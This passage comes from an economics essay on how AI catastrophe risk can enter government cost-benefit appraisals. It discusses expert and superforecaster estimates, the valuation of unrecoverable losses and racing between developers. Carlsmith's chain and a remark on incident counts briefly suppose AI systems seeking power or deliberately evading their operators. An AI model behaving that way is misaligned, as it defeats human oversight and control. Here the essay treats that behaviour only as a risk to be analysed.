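Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a lightly adapted version of the first question.

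According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. The same survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites this as part of why experts disagree. It is unclear whether learning the arguments makes people more worried or whether people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

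### A tournament on pandemics and AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, is especially useful here because the same people answered similar questions about pandemics and AI. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts.

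Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of AI risk, and that superforecasters are a small social group who may simply know one another's opinions.

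A catastrophe, in the tournament, meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | AI, by 2030 | AI, by 2050 | AI, by 2100 | Natural pathogens, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 1% |
| Experts on the subject | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.85% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, which Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The two groups nearly agree on natural pathogens, for which there is a historical record, but the experts' figure for AI by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters'. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. Extending Marani and colleagues' curve to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity gives a chance well above either group's forecast, roughly 2.5% to 8% by 2100, depending on how fast people die.

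Taken at face value, the experts' medians in the table imply an annual risk of about 0.04% until 2030, 0.23% from then until 2050 and 0.14% afterwards. Spreading the 12% evenly over the century would therefore understate the risk between 2030 and 2050, when these experts thought it would peak.

Discussion did not close the gap, and few participants changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

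In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the questions that divided them. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Experts rated only the subjects they knew, so as few as 34 people rated some risks.

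The experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities the highest average probability of catastrophe, at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4%). Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5%). Both averages fell to 12% when the experts imagined governments and companies making pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The intervals describe only the uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

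These figures are at least 60 times the tournament's for 2030. Different definitions explain much of the gap, because the Delphi study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the tournament required about 800 million. If AI losses had the same tail as epidemics, an event 800 times as deadly would be about 115 times as rare, and 21.5% would shrink to about 0.2%, which is within the tournament's range of 0.01% to 0.35%. There is no particular reason to think AI losses follow that curve, and the Delphi definition also included purely financial and political disasters. Still, the calculation suggests that the two results should not be treated as rival answers to the same question.

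An appraiser could easily repeat the British mistake by multiplying 21.5% by the cost of human extinction, which pairs the chance of a broad class of disasters with the harm from the worst one. It would also be wrong to combine the risks as if they were independent, because the study's categories overlap. Eighteen independent risks, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the researchers did not estimate a combined figure.

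They acknowledged the panel's other weaknesses. The experts had no track record in forecasting, some had nominated themselves, and each rated the risks in their own specialty, which experts may find especially alarming.

### Breaking the catastrophe into steps

Some analysts split a catastrophe into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each. The best-known example for AI is by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar reproduces. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that highly capable systems able to plan and act strategically become feasible by 2070. Given that, he gave an 80% chance that there are strong incentives to deploy them, and a 40% chance that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some deployed systems do seek power in ways that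 cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%. His estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%.

The product is sensitive to modest changes. Raising every link by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering every link by ten gives 6%. Doubting the chain itself can change the result much more. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes illustrative values, meant to represent a view like LeCun's, that bring the total to around 0.01%.

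A chain lets an appraiser update one link at a time and see what still needs investigating, which a single overall guess does not. An appraiser who now regards Carlsmith's first link as settled can set it to 100%, which raises the total to 21%, and then look for evidence on the other three.

Conditional forecasts are a simpler version of the same idea. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The difference amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. Officials can check whether models have passed the test.

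### Counting smaller incidents

Pandemic researchers can learn about large epidemics from small ones because observed epidemics span almost four orders of magnitude of intensity. In principle, an appraiser could do the same for AI by counting incidents at several levels of harm, estimating how quickly they become rarer as harm increases, and extrapolating to a catastrophe.

The difficulty is that the line must be extended far beyond the data. Suppose the largest recorded incidents kill ten people and the appraiser wants the frequency of events that kill a million. With the epidemic exponent of 0.71, the larger events are about 3,500 times as rare as the smaller ones. The figure is about 300 with an exponent of 0.5 and 100,000 with an exponent of 1. A small sample of incidents could not distinguish these exponents, yet the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than 300.

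Counts also rise when more people use AI or companies report more openly, even if each system is no less safe. And a catastrophe may not be a bigger version of a common incident. Chatbot errors could become rarer while the danger from a system that deliberately evades its operators grows. Counting works best for harms such as AI-assisted fraud and cybercrime, where small cases are frequent and large ones probably happen in much the same way. For loss of control, it is better to use incident counts to revise the probability of one step in a causal chain than to estimate the overall probability from counts alone.

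### How well forecasters have done

Some of these forecasters have made predictions that can now be checked. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions had an answer. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

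Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underrate technology in general. Forecasters had also underestimated AI before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests from 2021 onwards in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and experts underestimated it even more.

In a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. A 13-year shift between surveys little more than a year apart suggests that neither date deserves much confidence.

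Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and concluded that nearly all the forecasters had expected too little. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but reports that they had reached 94% by September.

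The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but that does not show that they are right about catastrophe. A catastrophe requires more than capable systems. People must also give the systems dangerous access, the systems or their users must do serious harm, and defences must fail. A forecaster could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still be badly wrong about these other conditions. In the tournament's data, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

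Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress should probably raise their estimates of the danger, because those estimates depend partly on when advanced AI arrives. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to substitute fully for human labour arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' under that assumption, and the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what advanced AI would do.

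Waiting will not settle that disagreement soon. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that outcome will fit the superforecasters' 0.01% and the experts' 0.35% almost equally well. Someone who initially gave the two forecasts equal credence would then favour the superforecasters by 50.1% to 49.9%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies this slow feedback as a reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

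### Whether to use the numbers at all

It would therefore be reasonable to keep such numbers out of an appraisal. The online essay *is it so much to ask* reports finding no aggregate forecast on existential risk that looked reliable, although its writer normally adopts such forecasts without much further thought. People also tend to drop a figure's caveats once it is in a spreadsheet, and an official who wants a particular result can pick whichever estimate supports it, the superforecasters' or the experts'. Hallett and the Royal Academy of Engineering both wanted planners to give likelihood less weight. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told Hallett's Inquiry that focusing on likelihood was a mistake, because an unlikely event can still have a huge impact if it happens.

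Leaving something out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to counting it as zero. The Council of Economic Advisers left out the cost of healthy people staying at home, which came to trillions of dollars. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, even when they do not state them.

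A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Averaged over the years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.13% implies about 220,000 expected deaths a year, and the experts' 12% about 1.2 million. Using the wrong group's estimate would put the expected deaths off by a factor of about six, but leaving the risk out would count none of them. For someone who shares LeCun's view, zero is a fair approximation, since a 0.01% chance over the same period gives only about 1,000 expected deaths a year.

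The reply also assumes that ministers base their decisions on the total. They can weigh a risk without a number, as they do with many threats to national security. But when measures compete for a fixed budget, those with estimated benefits have a clear advantage, and AI measures would probably lose funding to vaccine factories for that reason alone.

On balance, appraisals should include the forecast probabilities, as a range. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a precedent. It takes its probabilities of biological catastrophe from the tournament while acknowledging how far superforecasters and experts disagree. For AI, an appraiser could run the calculation with both groups' forecasts and with a sceptic's, pairing each probability with the definition of catastrophe its forecasters used. If a measure is worth funding under all three, the disagreement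 does not affect the decision. If the answer differs among them, break-even analysis can find the probability at which the measure becomes worth funding.

British officials could also have given a range for new coronaviruses, from their estimate of 200 deaths up to the scale of an influenza pandemic. The range would have been less precise than a single figure, but it would have included the actual death toll in 2020.

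## Valuing a loss that may be unrecoverable

Once an appraiser has a range of probabilities, they must value the loss. Both vaccine appraisals assumed that the economy would survive, but an AI catastrophe might leave no economy, or one that people no longer control.

### A loss that can happen only once

Suppose a disaster costs *L* whenever it strikes, has a chance *p* of striking in any year, and can strike again. The expected loss is *pL* every year. At a discount rate *r*, the expected loss in year *t* is worth *pL*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today, and adding up all future years gives a present value of

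*pL*/*r*.

Now suppose the disaster ends the series, so that it can happen only once. To strike in year *t*, it must have failed to strike in all the years before, and the chance of that sequence is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵗ⁻¹. Each year's term is therefore (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*) times the previous one, and the sum is

*pL*/(*r* + *p*).

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 3.5%, the repeatable loss has a present value of 0.286*L* and the once-only loss 0.222*L*, which is 22% smaller because society cannot lose the same thing twice. The benefit of prevention differs proportionally more. Permanently cutting the yearly probability from 1% to 0.9% is worth 0.029*L* if the disaster can recur but only 0.018*L* if it can't.

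An appraiser who changed only the formula would therefore conclude that extinction matters less than a recurring pandemic of the same size. The formula reflects how many times the loss can happen, not whether society recovers. Glennerster and colleagues counted only the next serious pandemic, so their sum also stops after one event, although pandemics recur. By contrast, Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, modelled disasters that lower consumption permanently and can still happen again.

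### Where irrecoverability enters

An unrecoverable loss is worse mainly because *L* is larger. *L* covers a few bad years if society recovers, but everything society would otherwise have had from then on if it doesn't. The table shows how much this matters, in years of income, when the yearly probability is 1% and income stays constant.

| Loss | *L* at 3.5% | Present value at 3.5% | Present value at 1.5% |
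|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year's income, repeatable | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| A fifth of all later income, once | 5.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| All later income, once | 28.6 | 6.3 | 26.7 |
| Everyone's life at $10 million each, once | 118 | 26 | 47 |

Losing all later income is 44 times as bad as the repeatable disaster at the higher discount rate and 80 times as bad at the lower one. The discount rate affects both the value of the income that would be lost and the value placed on a disaster that may be decades away. The last row uses American figures and holds the value of a life fixed.

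The second row could stand for a lasting loss of control in which most people survive. No good evidence supports the figure of a fifth, or any other figure. But an appraiser who counts only deaths would enter zero for such an outcome, and zero is surely worse than a rough guess.

After an unrecoverable catastrophe, society also loses the chance to learn and rebuild. After a pandemic, governments can correct their mistakes, as the British government did when it replaced its influenza scenario with disease X. In the example above, the first disaster accounts for 0.222*L* of the repeatable loss and later ones for 0.063*L*. Lessons that halved later damage would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.03*L*.

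Losing the option to act late matters more. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that vaccine factories begun only after a pandemic had started would still be worth $231 billion, but protection that arrives after an unrecoverable catastrophe is worthless.

### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the sum over 20 years gives roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones reaches this figure without counting people not yet born.

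The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire risk, which no available programme would do. Jones therefore built a model in which people give up consumption for a period (ten years in the baseline) to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of it. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones chose these values for illustration and tried wide ranges around them.

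| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the avoidable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |

When spending is very effective, the best amount to spend is lower because less money is needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

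These percentages appear too high, judging by other figures in the same paper. Jones calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk in the baseline is worth 60% of one year's GDP. The plan removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth 0.4 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, about four times as much.

The problem seems to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when working out how far the risk falls, but only one year when working out what people give up. If people bear the cost in all ten years, the first dollar brings a benefit of about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. This calculation applies to the March 2025 version. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified.

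The $100,000 figure does not depend on the model, and an appraiser can use it in a break-even analysis to find how much a measure must reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. In Jones's baseline, the same spending lowers the risk by a little over 0.03 points, so it would have to be about two and a half times as effective to break even. Nobody has measured its effectiveness, and the baseline could easily be wrong by more than that factor in either direction.

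### The comparison with COVID-19

Jones begins by comparing AI risk with the pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations, including that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

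The comparison is weaker than that, because the 4% of output lost helped to prevent an unknown number of deaths. The 0.3% is roughly the share of people who died despite the response. The lost output comes to about $3,400 per American. If it had removed only a 0.3% risk of death, Americans would have paid about $1.1 million per life saved, a ninth of the official value. If controls prevented seven-eighths of the deaths, as Marani and colleagues assumed in one estimate, the response averted a risk of about 2.1%, at a cost of some $160,000 per life.

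In an earlier study, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow arrived at a higher figure, finding that society would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths. They calculated the 28% from the value of a statistical life and an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, so it is not independent evidence that people place that value on a statistical life.

Nobody chose the 4% in advance, either. Output fell because frightened customers stayed at home and governments closed businesses, and part of that fall would have happened whatever governments did. People who stayed at home lowered their own risk that same week, whereas a taxpayer who contributes to AI safety research gets an imperceptible reduction in a risk that may be years away, and gets it whether or not they pay.

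Spending before 2020 is better evidence of what people will pay for protection beforehand, and it was very low. In 2019, for example, most American influenza vaccine still came from eggs. This evidence probably understates how much people value protection, since the market failures that the Council of Economic Advisers described would hold spending down even if people valued it highly. The pandemic does show that a rich country can lose 4% of its output in a year and recover, so a programme of that size would be affordable, though not necessarily worth the money.

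### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that, by the same rules it applies to road safety, the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one from these three sources at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. On those figures, an American's risk of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

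They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that, together, these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- A catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that is at least 181,500 lives saved on average.
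- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting for ten years at 7%, the highest rate in the federal guidance they cite, leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if it counts only the benefits to them. Shulman and Thornley chose several assumptions that weaken their own case. They also treated all the costs as falling at the start and all the benefits at the end. If the programme reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs at a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

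The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match the available evidence and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think this is a low bar, and it is for someone who accepts a risk of 1.85% a decade, since the measures need to remove only about a twentieth of it. But someone who puts the total risk below 0.1% has to reject the estimate, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only people now alive count.

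The items that Shulman and Thornley price add up to about $320 billion. Nearly $300 billion is for biological defence, including a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, and only up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They can defend the biological measures without forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. No similar calculation is available for the AI measures, because there has been no AI disaster of that size.

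At $646 billion for each 0.1 percentage points of risk removed, however, spending $10 billion on those AI measures is worthwhile if it lowers the decade's risk by only about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century is about 1% a decade, so the measures would have to remove less than a five-hundredth of the AI risk. A sceptic who put the decade's risk at 0.01% would need them to remove about 15% of it, which is much harder but not absurd. For AI, this calculation is more useful than the total for the whole programme, which an appraiser could too easily quote as though most of it concerned AI.

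### Values drawn from small risks

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. A typical policy changes a person's yearly risk of death by about one in 10,000, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. A 1% risk is 100 times larger, and the value may not hold for an event that kills everyone at once.

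People pay less per unit of risk reduction as the reduction grows, because each payment leaves them poorer. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, gives this as a reason to doubt that preventing 100,000 COVID-19 deaths was worth $1 trillion. The size of the effect depends on how long people have to pay. To avoid a 1% risk of death, someone who consumes $56,000 a year, values their life at $10 million, and is as risk averse as Jones assumes would pay about $36,000 out of a single year's consumption, or about $85,000 spread over ten years. Jones's $100,000 is therefore somewhat too high for a ten-year programme and far too high for a one-year emergency levy.

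The objection is weaker against Shulman and Thornley. The catastrophe they consider is enormous, but the programme changes each person's risk by only 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about one in 18,000 a year. That is within the range of risk changes from which the standard values were estimated. Most realistic AI measures would also change the risk by small amounts, so an appraiser can usually apply the standard value to that change without pricing the death of the whole population.

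Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that the values placed on individual lives need not add up across a country, because the total can exceed everything its population is likely to produce in the next 40 years. At $10 million each, 330 million American lives come to $3.3 quadrillion, or almost 120 years of GDP. No country could pay that, so the figure makes sense only for pricing small changes in risk.

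The other difficulty is that people may care about more than their own survival. Workers who accept a dangerous job expect their children and their country to outlive them, which could not happen if an event killed everyone. Hammitt suggests that the value may well be higher for risks that are dreaded, uncertain and catastrophic. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much higher, so it would be best to use the standard value in the main calculation and show a higher one as a variation.

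### People not yet born

The standard values also leave out future generations, because they have no wages or purchases from which to infer what they would pay. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, a cost-benefit analysis of the American response to the first wave of COVID-19, acknowledges that the preferences of children and the unborn are missing from present-day markets. Many philosophers regard the loss of all future generations as the main reason to prevent extinction.

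Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future people. If the absence of future people were an overwhelming moral loss, governments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in the risk. They might, for instance, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, and a democratic government could not sustain it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify most of the useful measures and reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much as these extreme policies would.

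This is a good argument for leaving future people out when deciding whether to spend more than governments do now, because a measure that passes without counting them would also pass if they were counted. Leaving them out also avoids a difficult philosophical dispute. But it can distort the choice among measures, because it ignores most of what makes extinction unrecoverable. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe that kills everyone is just 11% worse than one that kills nine people in ten, although humanity might recover from the second. A shelter that would allow a small group to survive and rebuild has almost no value on this basis, because it saves so few of the people now alive.

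Shulman and Thornley's partial answer is that governments should fund shelters and similar measures to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for humanity's future, just as they fund other things that voters value. Jones offers a rough way to include such concern in the calculation. One variation adds a single future generation, the same size as the present one, and values each life in it at twice that of a 40-year-old, who has already lived about half a life. This triples the value at stake. An appraiser could report the result with and without that factor, which is small enough not to outweigh everything else.

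### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people should give up today to secure one extra unit in the future. The answer depends on how poor they might be by then. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, someone reduced to 1% of today's consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as highly as someone at today's level. Very bad outcomes therefore count heavily even when they are improbable.

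If growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, disasters become rarer so quickly as they get worse that the average value of an extra unit of consumption stays finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for that uncertainty produces a distribution with fatter tails. The value of an extra unit then rises faster than the probability falls as disasters get worse, so the average is infinite. It remains infinite with any finite amount of data, since few of the observations will be of extreme disasters. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

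Weitzman made the answer finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, which he tied to what society would pay to avoid its own end. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of the present level. If it is worth 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. A one-in-10,000 chance of falling to the minimum adds about 1 to the average in the first case and about 100 in the second. The result therefore depends on the minimum, and nobody knows how to choose it.

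Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the form of the uncertainty and on how averse people are to risk. Valuing the loss as infinite would also not help a government choose among AI, asteroids and climate change, because it would justify unlimited spending on any measure that reduced any of these risks.

The theorem does not apply to an AI appraisal that counts only present lives, because the number of people who can die is limited. At $10 million per life, the loss of all Americans is $3.3 quadrillion, and reducing the chance of that loss by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion, which is large but still usable in an appraisal. The difficulty returns if the appraiser adds future generations, because there is no agreed limit on how many people might live or how well. Glennerster and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they had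 to choose a maximum severity for pandemics.

An appraiser can partly address this problem by reporting results for at least two limits on the loss, and by comparing measures that target the same catastrophe by how much each reduces its probability per dollar. The size of the loss then affects how much the government should spend in total, but not which of those measures it should buy first.

### More than one catastrophe

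Cost-benefit analysis normally evaluates projects one at a time and approves any whose benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck show that this can fail for catastrophes, because preventing one changes the value of preventing the others. In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. People would give up 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one of the two, but only 60% to prevent both. If prevention costs 35% for each disaster, either project looks worthwhile by itself. But after paying for one, people would give up only a third of what they have left to prevent the other, which is less than it costs, so they do best to prevent only one.

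The only general way to find the best set of projects is to compare every combination, because starting with the best project and working down the list can give the wrong answer. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three disasters in which the first is the best one to prevent if only one can be chosen, yet the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

They then applied the method to seven real threats, using figures they call rough. With moderate risk aversion, society should prevent five of them, including a "mega-virus", nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. It should not try to prevent earthquakes or a climate catastrophe, even though the benefit of preventing each exceeds the cost. With stronger risk aversion, preventing a climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile and preventing bioterrorism does not. Their 2015 list did not include AI, and adding it could change which of the other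 threats are worth preventing.

How much this matters depends on the size of the programme. Martin and Pindyck agree that the usual rule works for a limited number of projects that are small relative to the economy. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of American GDP, so an appraiser can safely assess it alone. Jones considers AI spending of 5% of GDP or more, which would compete directly with pandemic preparedness, so a government should appraise the two together.

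In Martin and Pindyck's model, other threats make prevention more valuable, because they would leave society poorer and less able to bear another loss. A risk of extinction from AI has the opposite effect, because some of the pandemics a government is preparing for might never happen. A yearly extinction risk acts like an addition to the discount rate. At 1% a year, it lowers the present value of all future pandemic losses from 0.286*L* to 0.222*L* in the earlier example. The reduction is much smaller for a vaccine factory whose benefits are likely to come within ten years than for one whose benefits are spread over a century.

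## Accounting for developers who create the risk

Building a vaccine factory does not change the chance that an animal virus will start infecting people, although human activities such as farming and the wildlife trade do. Glennerster and colleagues could therefore hold the yearly probability of a serious pandemic fixed at about 1% and compare the world with and without the factories.

AI risk responds to policy because it depends on how fast developers build more capable systems and how much effort they put into safety. Both can change when a government acts or companies expect it to. This complicates an appraisal in three ways. The baseline without a policy is a forecast of what companies will do, prevention can mean losing benefits as well as spending money, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

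### The baseline is a forecast of behaviour

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to show how much the baseline depends on developers' behaviour. In the model, three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each company puts into research, developing the same technology takes 69 months and the probability is 6%. When Gan assumes a 25% risk from racing instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

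The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of companies, here three, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that depends on who wins the race, set at one half. *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Its value of 0.075 means that a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The first term comes to 0.75% and the second to 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If the companies decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Racing companies require a reduction 33 times as large because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and loses ground to its rivals by waiting.

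Gan chose *κ* to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real companies behave this way. The 75% is also illustrative and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is more useful for showing that an appraiser cannot state the risk from AI without saying how developers will behave.

That choice affects the value of every policy. Suppose a law would reduce the risk over a decade to 0.5%. If companies would otherwise leave it at 1%, the law removes 0.5 percentage points. If they would have reduced it to 0.6% on their own, the law removes only 0.1 percentage points and is worth a fifth as much.

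An appraiser who wrote a baseline in August 2026 would have had to revise it within weeks. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits.

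A forecaster who publishes a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has presumably allowed for some regulation. An appraiser who uses that 12% as the risk without regulation will understate what regulation achieves.

The baseline can also move when policy and companies' intentions stay the same. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, others can reproduce it more and more cheaply. As more people can afford it, a control that works this year may be much weaker in five years. An appraiser should therefore assume that the benefit of such a control declines over time.

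### How developers can offset a safety measure

Companies may respond to better safety by developing faster. In one of Gan's experiments, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because each month of delay now reduces the risk by less, they speed up, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster development cancelled 26 to 34% of the gain.

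Requiring more safety work has a similar result. When every company must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the companies raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited research.

Gan applies this to the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to internal controls on their AI models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. They did not agree to penalties or a limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement can make development safer but leaves each company with the same reasons to hurry.

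Real companies may respond less than this, or not at all. Nobody has measured the response, and the model leaves out customers' demand for safe products. But an appraiser can easily test whether a measure would still be worth buying if a third of its benefit disappeared. The vaccine appraisals did not need to correct the chance of a pandemic in this way.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

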